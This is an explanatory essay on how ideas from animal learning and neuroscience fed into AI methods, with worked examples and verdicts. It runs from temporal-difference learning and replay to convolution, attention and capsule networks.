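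Suppose R is 1 and a is 0.2. The light's strength rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488 over the first three trials, and reaches 0.988 after 20. When the tone is then added, the error is only 0.012 and the two cues split it equally, so the tone's strength never rises above 0.006, however long training continues. If a rat gets both cues from the start, the first error is 1 and each cue ends at 0.5. If an experimenter instead trains the light and the tone separately until each has a strength of 1, then presents them together with the usual meal, the total is 2 and the error is −1. The rule therefore predicts that both cues will lose strength even though food still follows them, and in experiments they do.

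The engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had already published essentially this equation in 1960, as a rule for adjusting the weights of a simple pattern recogniser. AI researchers therefore did not need animal psychology to get the idea of learning from errors.

The rule treats a whole trial as a single event, so it cannot represent whether the cue or the food came first, though a cue normally has to begin before the food for an animal to learn from it. The rule also fails to explain one of Pavlov's experiments. He trained a dog to salivate at a metronome, then showed it a black square followed by the metronome, without food. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square. According to the rule, the metronome contributes a strength of 1 on these trials and R is 0, so the error is −1 and the dog should have learned that the square means no food.

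### Temporal-difference learning

Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto, then at the University of Massachusetts, began from these failures. Building on the ideas of Harry Klopf, who thought that AI had neglected the drive to seek rewards, they published models of animal conditioning from 1981 that ran in real time instead of trial by trial. Their main change was to adjust each prediction toward the one that follows it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday when asked on Monday, and 75% when asked on Tuesday. An ordinary learning method corrects Monday's forecast only after Saturday's weather is known. Temporal-difference (TD) learning raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's figure is available.

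At each step the learner calculates the TD error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

and adds a × δ to V(now). V is the learner's estimate of all the reward still to come, r is the reward that arrives during the step, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If nothing follows, V(next) is zero and the formula reduces to the Rescorla-Wagner error.

In this example, an animal sees a light, hears a tone, hears a click, and then gets food worth 1. The value of a is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and all three estimates start at zero.

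| Run | Error after light | Error after tone | Error after click (food arrives) | V(light) | V(tone) | V(click) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Many | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first run, only the click gains strength. On the second, the tone gains strength because the click, which now has some value, follows it. The light first gains strength on the third run. The prediction of food therefore moves one step earlier with each run, and the error at the moment of eating shrinks. This explains Pavlov's black square, which gains value because it leads to the metronome, which already has a high value.

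The TD model also predicted a result that nobody had seen. In ordinary blocking, the light and the tone start together. If the tone starts earlier, animals should still learn about the tone, and the light should lose the strength it already had. James Kehoe, Bernard Schreurs and Peita Graham tested this in 1987 on rabbits, using the inner eyelid that a rabbit closes to protect its eye, and the prediction held. The model still has gaps. For example, neither the basic TD model nor the Rescorla-Wagner rule explains why animals are slow to learn about a cue that they have met many times without consequence.

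### Does the borrowed part give the gain?

A method that models learning in rabbits well may not work well for machines. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) tested temporal-difference learning as an engineering method, on a task chosen for its simplicity. Seven positions, A to G, lie in a row. A walk starts in the middle, moves one step left or right with equal probability, and stops at either end. The learner estimates the probability of finishing at the right-hand end from each of the five inner positions. The correct answers, from left to right, are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

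Sutton's method has a setting, λ, that controls how far back a change in prediction reaches. A prediction made k steps earlier is adjusted by λᵏ times the correction. With λ at 1, the method makes exactly the same changes as the Widrow-Hoff rule, which learns only from how each walk ended. With λ at 0, only the latest prediction changes. Comparing values of λ therefore changes only the borrowed part, while the data, the inputs and the number of weights stay fixed.

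Sutton tested the method on 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner saw each set repeatedly until its estimates settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest error and λ = 1 the largest. When it saw each set only once, with the best learning rate for each λ, a λ of about 0.3 gave the smallest error and λ = 1 again gave the largest. Few claims that cognitive science inspired a better AI design have been tested against such a closely matched baseline, although the task was tiny.

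Sutton explains the advantage of TD learning with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In a new game, the player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from it into the bad one and then wins by luck. A method that learns only from final outcomes rates the unfamiliar position as good. TD learning rates it as probably bad, because it led to a bad position. TD learning has an inductive bias, because it relies on the assumption that the current position contains everything relevant to what happens next. If players who reach the bad position from the unfamiliar one always win, that assumption is false and TD learning can do worse.

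The best-known early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM around 1992. His earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned from moves that human experts preferred and had won a computer tournament in 1989. TD-Gammon started with a plain description of the board and reached roughly Neurogammon's level by playing about 300,000 games against itself. Once Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features, TD-Gammon played much better than any earlier program.

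Self-play explains some of TD-Gammon's strength, but TD learning added a good deal. In 1998, Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair tested whether self-play could account for that strength without TD learning. They started with a similar network, altered its weights at random and kept the altered version when it won a few games. Their network won 40% of its games against a standard benchmark program, which is a lot for so crude a method. Tesauro then ran his 1992 networks against the same benchmark, and they did substantially better.

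TD learning's advantage is less general in large networks. In 2018, Artemij Amiranashvili and colleagues repeated the comparison on three-dimensional games in which the learner sees only images. As in the older studies, TD learning beat methods that learn from the total reward of a whole episode. But it did not beat a method that learns from the total reward over a fixed number of future steps, even when rewards were rare or delayed.

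Engineers could have reached TD learning without psychology, and in part they had. Sutton names Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 as the earliest use of a TD method. Samuel adjusted the score of one position towards the score of a later one, and he seems to have taken the idea from Claude Shannon's proposal about chess, without reference to animals. Ian Witten published a TD rule for automatic control in the 1970s. Sutton and Barto started from animal learning and noticed these connections only later. But the general version that others took up came from psychologists' work on conditioning, and the random-walk experiment isolates the mechanism that Sutton and Barto added to account for conditioning. The verdict on TD learning is "Confirmed", and the claim rests on psychology, since nobody had yet found a TD error in a brain.

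### Dopamine, and ideas that travelled the other way

That discovery came in the 1990s. Researchers had long linked reward with midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys with the TD error. In one task, a small light came on, and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice.

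At first most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. The TD formula gives the same three results. In the example above, unexpected food produces an error of +1. After training, food that arrives on time produces 0, and food that fails to arrive produces −1. The light comes without warning, so it produces a positive error of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. In *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, Hollerman and Schultz (1998) recorded from monkeys while they were still learning and concluded that the neurons seem to follow the error as it shrinks.

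These recordings show a match, and a later experiment tested whether the signal causes learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment with rats, using light pulses to make dopamine neurons fire when the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue, which blocking would normally have prevented. But the match is incomplete. Schultz and colleagues report that the neurons also respond to new stimuli unrelated to reward, at least the first few times, and that puffs of air and drops of salty water produce no such burst. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues published experiments in mice that they think fit another theory better, in which dopamine prompts the animal to look back for the cause of a meaningful event.

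TD learning works equally well in machines whichever account of dopamine is right. The recordings are evidence about brains, and the theory used to interpret them came from computer science work that drew on animal psychology.

Distributional reinforcement learning also moved from AI to neuroscience. An ordinary learner estimates the average future reward. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a learner that estimates how likely each amount of reward is, and it set new records on Atari video games. They justified the design mathematically. In 2020 Dabney and colleagues looked for the same kind of estimate in another laboratory's recordings of dopamine neurons in mice.

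The model uses many learners that weigh positive and negative prediction errors differently. If the reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, a learner that weighs both kinds of error equally settles at 5. One that weighs positive errors four times as heavily settles at 8, where the upward and downward adjustments balance, because 4 × (10 − 8) = 8 − 0. One with the opposite weighting settles at 2. Together, the learners' estimates describe the spread of rewards as well as the average. If dopamine neurons work like this, some should signal a positive error for a middling reward while others signal a negative one.

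*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises evidence that dopamine neurons behave as distributional reinforcement learning predicts. The neurons differ in the amount of reward at which their response changes from negative to positive, and in how strongly they respond to good and bad surprises. These two properties are correlated across neurons, as the model requires, and researchers reconstructed the spread of rewards from the recordings. According to the same paper, these findings do not explain how the differences between neurons arise. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* extends the result to single neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* describes a possible circuit in which one group of cells learns mostly from positive errors and another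 mostly from negative ones.

Distributional learning is rated "Named afterwards", and even the engineering explanation for its success is uncertain. The Atari learner sorted rewards into bins and learned to pick the right bin, whereas earlier learners produced a single number. In 2024, Jesse Farebrother and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a learner trained on bins, but estimating only the average, did as well or better. Much of the gain may therefore come from the form of the training signal rather than from knowing the spread of rewards.

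### Experience replay

In a 1992 paper, Long-Ji Lin, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, argued that a learning program wastes most of its experience if it uses each experience once and then discards it. Some experiences are rare, he argued, and some, such as those involving damage, are harmful to repeat. He tested a method he called experience replay, in which a simulated creature that had to find food and avoid enemies stored its experiences and learned from them again. He wanted to make better use of limited experience, and he did not derive the method from the brain.

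In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published a study of cells in the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming memories. They reported that cells that had fired together while a rat explored were likely to fire together again while it slept. The next year McNaughton, James McClelland and Randall O'Reilly proposed a reason. A network that learns new things one after another tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, so the brain might store new memories quickly in the hippocampus and feed them slowly to the cortex, mixed with older ones.

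DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, or DQN, combined replay with deep networks and learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. The network estimates the future score for each possible joystick action and learns from a version of the TD error. DQN stores its last million experiences and draws 32 at random for each update. It calculates V(next) with a target network, a frozen copy of itself that is refreshed every 10,000 updates. Without the copy, each update would also shift the value that the network is trained to match. In the 2015 paper in *Nature*, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues called replay biologically inspired and pointed to the hippocampus, but they made no such claim for the target network.

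They also tested every combination of the two parts, with three learning rates for each, training for 10 million frames, a fifth of the full run. The table gives the scores. Its last column is the interaction, which is positive when the two parts together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate gains.

| Game | Both parts | Replay only | Target network only | Neither | Interaction |
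|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 | +69.1 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 | +62.1 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 4,102.8 | 2,867.7 | 1,453.0 | +1,929.1 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 | +1,344.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 | +191.4 |

Removing replay lowered DQN's score by 97% on Breakout and 66% on Space Invaders. Replay mattered more than the target network in four of the five games tested. In Seaquest, the target network mattered slightly more, though it has no counterpart in the hippocampal account of replay.

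This ablation shows that DQN needed replay, but not that it needed a memory like the brain's. Consecutive frames of a game are almost identical, and a network that trains on them in order adjusts itself to whatever is on the screen. Drawing stored frames at random breaks up the sequence. In 2016 Mnih and colleagues got the same effect without a store, by having 16 copies of a program play separate games at once and pool what they learned. The new system beat DQN's results in half the training time, on an ordinary processor. DQN's replay also differs from replay in the hippocampus, where cells often replay a whole route in sequence, sometimes backwards. Replaying surprising events more often might imitate the brain more closely. Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2015 by favouring experiences with large TD errors, and their agent outscored ordinary DQN on 41 of 49 games. They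 cited evidence from rodents, but engineers had used the same principle for planning since 1993.

William Fedus and colleagues (2020) studied why replay helps by comparing DQN with Rainbow, a DeepMind agent that adds six improvements to DQN. When they enlarged the replay store from one million experiences to ten million, Rainbow improved substantially but DQN hardly changed. They then added Rainbow's components to DQN, and removed them from Rainbow, one at a time. Only the n-step return determined whether a larger store helped. With this component, the learner adds up several real rewards before it relies on its own estimate of later ones.

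This result was hard to explain in theory, because old experiences come from an older and worse version of the player. Adding up several of that version's rewards should mislead the current one unless the learner corrects for the difference, which Rainbow does not do. Fedus and colleagues suspected that n-step returns are noisier and that a larger store averages out the noise. When they made the games less random, the benefit shrank but did not disappear, so noise explains only part of it. Neither research on the hippocampus nor the mathematics had led anyone to expect that the value of a bigger memory would depend on n-step returns.

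Replay was more than 20 years old when DQN used it, and Lin had justified it without theories of how the brain's memory systems cooperate, so the verdict is "Named afterwards". Hassabis and colleagues do present DQN's replay as directly inspired by those theories, and some of DQN's builders may well have had them in mind. In 2025 and 2026, TD errors are still standard in training game players and robots, and replay is common where experience is hard to collect. But GRPO, a popular way of training language models by reward and the method behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, scores whole answers and uses neither TD errors nor replay.

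### Curiosity

A learner that starts with random actions learns nothing until one of them produces a reward. The usual remedy is ε-greedy, in which the program usually takes the action it estimates to be best and occasionally takes a random one. This fails in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring.

Animals explore even without a reward. In the 1950s Harry Harlow's monkeys took mechanical puzzles apart unrewarded, and psychologists such as Daniel Berlyne treated curiosity as a drive in its own right. AI researchers turned this idea into a novelty bonus, an extra reward that the program generates when it reaches something unfamiliar. Statisticians had an independent reason for such bonuses, since a gambler choosing among several slot machines does well to favour those he has tried least.

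Deepak Pathak and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published the best-known version of this bonus in 2017. One network predicts what the program will see after its next action, and the bonus is the size of the prediction error. If the network predicted raw images, the program could keep earning a bonus by watching swaying leaves, because their movements are hard to predict. A second network therefore learns to infer the program's action from the views before and after it, and the first network uses only the features that the second learns for this task. Those features should leave out anything that the program can't influence and that doesn't affect it. With no reward except the bonus, the program learned to get through about 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

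Later tests raised doubts about both the features and the bonus. In 2018 Yuri Burda, Pathak and colleagues trained programs on 54 games and simulated worlds with the curiosity bonus as the only reward. In many of them, features from a fixed network with random weights worked about as well as learned features, although the learned ones transferred better to new levels of Super Mario Bros. They also placed a television in a maze and let the program change the channel. The program could not predict the random channels, so it kept getting a bonus for changing them and took much longer to learn the way to the goal.

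Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues (2020) made a fairer comparison than earlier papers, which had tested each bonus inside a different agent. They added several bonuses, including Pathak's, to the same Rainbow agent and compared them with plain ε-greedy. The bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge but brought no meaningful gain across the standard set of hard-exploration games. On games where exploration is easy, the bonuses that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than ε-greedy. These results held when they tuned the bonuses on the easy games, and when they trained on the hard games for a billion frames instead of 200 million. Taïga and colleagues suspect that much of the reported progress on Montezuma's Revenge came from changes to the networks.

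Novelty bonuses are still used in a few very hard games. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which uses them, became the first program to beat a standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. It needed nearly 80 billion frames, and it adjusts the weight it gives to novelty during training, so it can largely ignore the bonus where it does not help. The comparison with human curiosity presents the novelty bonus as a general way to make machines learn better, and by that standard the verdict is "No lasting gain".

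## Convolution, attention, external memory and capsules, 1980 to 2021

Temporal-difference learning uses a borrowed rule for updating a learner's estimates. Researchers have also borrowed ideas about the design of the network itself: which units should connect, how the network finds what it needs in its input, and where it stores information. The oldest of these ideas still in wide use began with recordings from the brains of cats.

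### Convolution and the visual cortex

In 1959 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single neurons in the cat's visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that receives signals from the eyes. A typical neuron responded to a bar or edge at one angle, and only within a small patch of the animal's view. Over the next few years they distinguished simple cells, which respond only when the edge is in the right place, from complex cells, which respond to it anywhere within a somewhat larger patch. They suggested that each complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle in neighbouring places.

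Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this suggestion into a working network, the Neocognitron, around 1980. It alternates two kinds of layer. In one, each unit detects a feature, such as a short stroke, in a small patch of the image, and the network repeats each detector at every position. In the other, a unit responds if any detector in a small neighbourhood is active, so shifting the image slightly has little effect. Later layers combine strokes into corners and corners into characters. The Neocognitron learned its features without labels, by strengthening whichever units responded most to a pattern.

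Yann LeCun, who joined Bell Labs in 1988, kept this wiring but trained his networks on labelled examples with backpropagation, the standard algorithm for working out how each weight contributed to an error. In lecture slides, LeCun (2009) calls the result a Hubel-Wiesel architecture but says the biological inspiration does not extend to the learning algorithm. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio also trace the idea of connecting units to small patches to the Perceptron, a neural network of the early 1960s, and say the idea arose almost simultaneously with Hubel and Wiesel's discovery.

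The wiring imposes two constraints on a network, local connections and weight sharing, which reduce the number of parameters. In a layer of 8 × 8 units above an image of 16 × 16 pixels, connecting every unit to every pixel takes 64 × 256 = 16,384 weights, plus one constant (a bias) for each unit, or 16,448 parameters. If each unit connects only to a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, the count drops to 64 × 9 + 64 = 640. If all 64 units also share the same nine weights but keep their own biases, it drops to 73. Each unit then responds to the same small pattern in a different part of the image. This operation is called convolution, and the resulting grid of responses is called a feature map.

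In 1989 LeCun compared five networks on handwritten digits. He started with 120 digits drawn with a computer mouse and shifted each one to four horizontal positions. He trained the networks on 320 of the resulting 480 images and tested them on the other 160. All five learned the training images perfectly, so their accuracy differed only on the test images.

| Network | Hidden layers | Parameters | Test images correct |
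|---|---|---|---|
| Net-1 | None | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| Net-2 | One, fully connected | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Net-3 | Two, local connections | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Net-4 | Two, local, first layer shares weights | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Net-5 | Two, local, both layers share weights | 1,060 | 98.4% |

Local connections alone made little measurable difference. Net-3 classified about two more test images correctly than Net-2, and it also had an extra layer. Weight sharing in the first layer raised accuracy by 5.5 points, and sharing in the second raised it by another 4.4. Sharing also allowed more detectors, so Net-4 has two feature maps in its first layer where Net-3 has one, and Net-5 has four in its second. The table therefore shows the combined effect of sharing and the extra detectors, with the number of parameters nearly constant. The sideways shifts in the data also suited a network that treats a stroke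 the same way wherever it appears.

Hubel and Wiesel found similar detectors repeated across the visual field. Weight sharing builds the same pattern into a network by keeping the connections at different positions identical, which a brain has no obvious way to do for distant neurons. Most of the gain in 1989 came from weight sharing, which Fukushima had already used.

LeCun's group then applied the design to postcodes from US mail. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* describes a network that learned all its connections through training, whereas people had chosen the first few layers of an earlier version by hand. By 2001, machines using a later version were reading an estimated 20 million cheques a day. In 2012 a much larger convolutional network, AlexNet, won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and convolution dominated computer vision for the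 rest of the decade.

### The Vision Transformer

An early result hinted that data could replace these constraints. Around 1990, researchers who trained networks on large collections of handwritten characters found that the number of connections had surprisingly little effect on accuracy. They suggested that a large and representative training sample might matter most. The real test came thirty years later with the transformer, which Google researchers had designed for translation in 2017. Almost nothing in a transformer's design favours neighbouring elements, because every element can draw on every other from the first layer onwards.

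In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into square patches and fed them to an almost unmodified transformer, as if each patch were a word. Their Vision Transformer has to learn which patches are neighbours. Cutting the picture into patches and processing each patch with the same weights build in a little knowledge of images, but far less than convolution does.

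Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared the Vision Transformer with ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time. After training on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labelled photographs, the Vision Transformer scored a few points below ResNets of similar size, and its large version did worse than its smaller one. With 14 million images, the two versions did about equally well. With 303 million, the large version reached 87.76% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a big ResNet trained on the same images, and used about 7% of the ResNet's computing time. On random subsets of the 303 million images, a small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when both trained on 9 million images, but better when both trained on 90 million or more. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

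*On the Bias Against Inductive Biases* (2021) describes a more extreme case, image-GPT, which reads a picture as a sequence of pixels instead of patches, with the colours reduced to 9-bit codes. It relies on great size and depth to learn what convolution would have supplied. Its best ImageNet score was 72%, but it learned its features without labels, so this figure is not directly comparable with the others.

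Brooks argued, in reply to Sutton, that learning from scratch what convolution builds in would take far more computation. The Vision Transformer did need many more images than its convolutional rival, but less computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that training schedules and other settings also affect efficiency, and a later result supports the warning. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and matched the performance of Vision Transformers that had used similar amounts of compute.

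The verdict on convolution is "Confirmed", and the prediction came from neuroscience. Fukushima based the wiring on recordings of neurons, and networks that had it beat networks without it on the same data. The Vision Transformer qualifies this verdict by showing that the advantage depends on the amount of training data. Convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern usually means the same thing wherever it appears in an image, so the network doesn't have to learn this from examples. This helps a lot with a few hundred images, adds several points of accuracy with a million, and helps little or not at all with hundreds of millions.

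### Do better networks resemble the brain more closely?

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues at MIT compared many networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing where neurons respond to whole objects. For each neuron, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's units to predict its response, then tested the prediction on new images. The better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the neurons' responses. This is the pattern one would expect if networks work well because they resemble the visual system. The best network accounted for about half of the variation that any model could have explained.

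Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, note that an earlier study found a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy on ImageNet and the match to IT cortex, but that this correlation weakened among the best networks. They tested 135 networks, including convolutional networks, Vision Transformers and networks trained without labels, and found that the match to IT neurons got worse as accuracy rose. One small network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as a much larger one with 84.9%. The recordings were limited to two monkeys, 14 images per monkey and fewer than a hundred neurons, but the same trend appeared in three other sets of recordings from a public benchmark.

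Linsley and colleagues also looked at which parts of an image mattered to the neurons and the networks. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually appear near faces, whereas the most accurate networks often relied on the background. To change this, the researchers trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on parts of an image that people had not marked as important. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others, with no changes to their wiring, which suggests that the mismatch comes mainly from the training data and methods. A 2025 paper put the conclusion in its title, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*.

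Even the networks that predict neurons well may work differently inside. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study by Kohitij Kar, Sabine Muzellec and colleagues, who tested both whether a network's units predict a monkey's neurons, as is usual, and whether the neurons predict the units. They used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, and 300 more in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' units less well. The imbalance did not appear between one animal's neurons and another's, so it is unlikely to be a flaw in the method. The units that did match the brain were also better at predicting human behaviour.

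These studies are mainly about whether networks are good models of the brain, and the harmonised training and the reverse test are progress on that question. As advice to engineers, the claim that a closer match to visual cortex brings higher accuracy gets the verdict "No lasting gain". The 2014 correlation held while networks were still worse than people at recognising objects. Once engineers could raise accuracy by increasing scale, the most accurate networks were no longer the most brain-like.

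### Attention

Ullman (2019) notes in *Using neuroscience to develop artificial intelligence* that deep networks leave out almost everything known about neurons. He lists spatial attention among the few brain-inspired additions, but the form of attention that spread through AI came from machine translation.

In early 2014, neural translators used an encoder to read the source sentence word by word and compress it into a single fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder to write the translation from that list. Long sentences did not fit well into the list. The course chapter *Attention* has students first build such a system and see its accuracy fall sharply as the input gets longer.

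Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the decoder look back at the whole source sentence. Their encoder keeps a vector *h* for every source word. Before the decoder writes each new word, a small network gives every source word *j* a score *e*ⱼ for how relevant it is at that moment. The decoder turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 and takes the weighted average:

αⱼ = exp(*e*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ₖ)

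*c* = Σⱼ αⱼ*h*ⱼ

Suppose the source is "the black cat", the next French word should be "chat", and the scores for the three source words are 0, 1 and 3. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, which sum to 23.80. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so the decoder works mainly from the vector for "cat". Nobody labels which words correspond. Because every step is smooth, the training algorithm can adjust the scoring network along with everything else.

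*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, as summarized by a reader on Notes by Lex, reports English-to-French results in BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation overlaps with human ones. Among systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the one without attention scored 17.82 and the one with it scored 26.75. Longer training raised the attention model's score to 28.45, still below the 33.30 of Moses, an established system built from phrase tables. On sentences with no unknown words, the attention model scored 36.15 and Moses scored 35.63.

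The two neural translators were not perfectly matched, because the encoder in the attention model also read the sentence backwards and so had more parameters. Attention let a smaller system handle long sentences, but in the same year Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google reached 34.8 on this test without it, by combining five much larger networks.

In December 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published an email in which Bahdanau describes how he came up with the idea. He was an intern in Bengio's laboratory and doubted that anyone should cram a sentence into one vector. He first planned a program with two cursors, one moving through the source and one through the translation, that would consider every path the cursors could take. That was too hard to build in the five weeks left of his internship. He tried moving both cursors in step, which sort of worked. He then realized that the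 decoder could learn where to put its cursor. He says this was partly inspired by translation exercises in his English lessons at school, in which the eyes move back and forth between the two texts. He called the system RNNSearch, and Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the last passes over the paper. Cho gives a consistent account in SuperDataScience's interview *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI*, describing how Bahdanau arrived one morning with the idea and worked through it on paper.

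Psychologists use "attention" to mean something different. Grace Lindsay's 2020 review, *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines it as the flexible control of limited computational resources. A person who attends to one thing misses others. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of the people counting passes in a basketball video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Bahdanau's decoder, by contrast, scores every source word each time it writes a word. Translating a 50-word sentence into 50 words takes 2,500 scores that the older translator did not need, so attention adds computation.

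The verdict on attention is "Named afterwards". The psychology of attention contributed only the name. Bahdanau did draw on human behavior, but his source was a schoolroom memory of how his own eyes moved, and he turned to it after two attempts driven by engineering. The gain from attention was large and has lasted. The transformer dropped the word-by-word encoder and decoder and relied on attention throughout, and it has outlasted many proposed improvements, few of which held up in later audits.

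### Neural Turing Machines and working memory

Seven weeks after Bahdanau's paper, Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of DeepMind published the Neural Turing Machine, which uses nearly the same weighted average to read from a separate memory. An ordinary recurrent network, which reads its input step by step, stores what it remembers in the activity of its own units, so new information tends to disturb old. The Neural Turing Machine adds a table of numbers, which had 128 rows in most tests. To read, the network produces a key, compares it with every row, converts the similarities into weights and takes the weighted average of the rows. To write, it partly erases the rows in proportion to their weights and adds new content. It can also shift its weights to the next row, which lets it step through a list.

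Graves and colleagues justified the neural Turing machine partly by comparing it with working memory, the system that holds a few items in mind while a person uses them. They cited the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven chunks, and Alan Baddeley's model, in which a central executive directs attention and operates on the contents of short-term stores. But the machine is named after Alan Turing's theoretical computer, and its memory table is more like computer memory than the short-term store Miller described.

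In one test, a Neural Turing Machine had to read a sequence of random patterns and then reproduce it. Graves and colleagues trained it on sequences of up to 20 patterns, and it copied sequences of 120 with few errors. An LSTM, the standard recurrent network, began to fail soon after 20, although it had about 1.35 million parameters and the smallest Neural Turing Machine had about 17,000.

This advantage on small, artificial tasks did not carry over to practical systems. DeepMind published a more elaborate successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, in 2016. Both machines were hard to train and had to process their input one step at a time. The transformer, published the following year, has no separate table. It keeps a vector for every word it has read and uses attention to access them all, so it never has to learn what to write or erase. It also processes all the words of a training text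 at once, which suits graphics chips.

The transformer won because it could learn from enormous amounts of text, not because it was better at the Neural Turing Machine's own task of copying sequences. In 2018 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer to copy sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested it on sequences of 400, where it got only about half of the symbols right. The verdict on the Neural Turing Machine is "No lasting gain", and the claim rests on psychology. Builders of language-model agents have since returned to separate memories, mostly stored text that the agent looks up.

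### Capsule networks

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, had long thought that convolutional networks process images in the wrong way. He objected to pooling, the step that Fukushima took from complex cells, and in 2014 called it "a big mistake". A pooling unit signals that a feature is somewhere in its neighbourhood but discards its exact position.

Hinton's argument came from how people perceive shapes. In the late 1970s he asked people to imagine a wire cube balanced on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above it, and to point to the remaining corners. Most people point to four places in a level ring, but there are six remaining corners, and they zigzag between two heights. Hinton concluded that people know a cube relative to a frame lined up with its faces, and lose much of that knowledge when they must use a different one. He therefore thought a vision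 system should explicitly represent an object's position and orientation, and how each part sits within the whole.

When a face tilts, the nose and mouth tilt with it, so the relation between nose and face stays the same from every viewpoint. A network that stored this relation could recognise a face at an angle it had never seen. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) notes that human vision is quite insensitive to affine transformations, such as shifting, turning, stretching and slanting, while convolutional networks handle them only after training on many transformed examples.

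Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton published a working capsule network in 2017. A capsule is a small group of units whose output is a vector. The vector's length represents how likely it is that some part or object is present, and its direction represents properties such as angle and size. Each part capsule multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to predict the vector of each possible whole. Such a prediction is called a vote. If several parts cast similar votes for a face, there probably is a face. An algorithm called dynamic routing then decides how strongly to connect each part to each whole:

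1. Each part starts by dividing its connection equally among the possible wholes.
2. Each whole adds up its votes, weighted by these connections, and a "squashing" function shrinks the total so that its length falls between 0 and 1.
3. Each part compares its vote with the result, strengthens its connection to wholes that agree with it and weakens the others. The network then repeats steps 2 and 3, usually for three rounds in all.

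Suppose each of three parts could belong to a face or a house. Their votes for the face are all (2, 0), and their votes for the house are (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 2). Every connection starts at 0.5, so the weighted votes add up to (3, 0) for the face and (0, 1) for the house. The squashing function turns a length *s* into *s*² / (1 + *s*²), so the face scores 0.90 and the house 0.50. After one update, the first two parts' connections to the face are 0.86 and the third's is 0.69. The face's score rises to 0.96 and the house's falls to 0.28.

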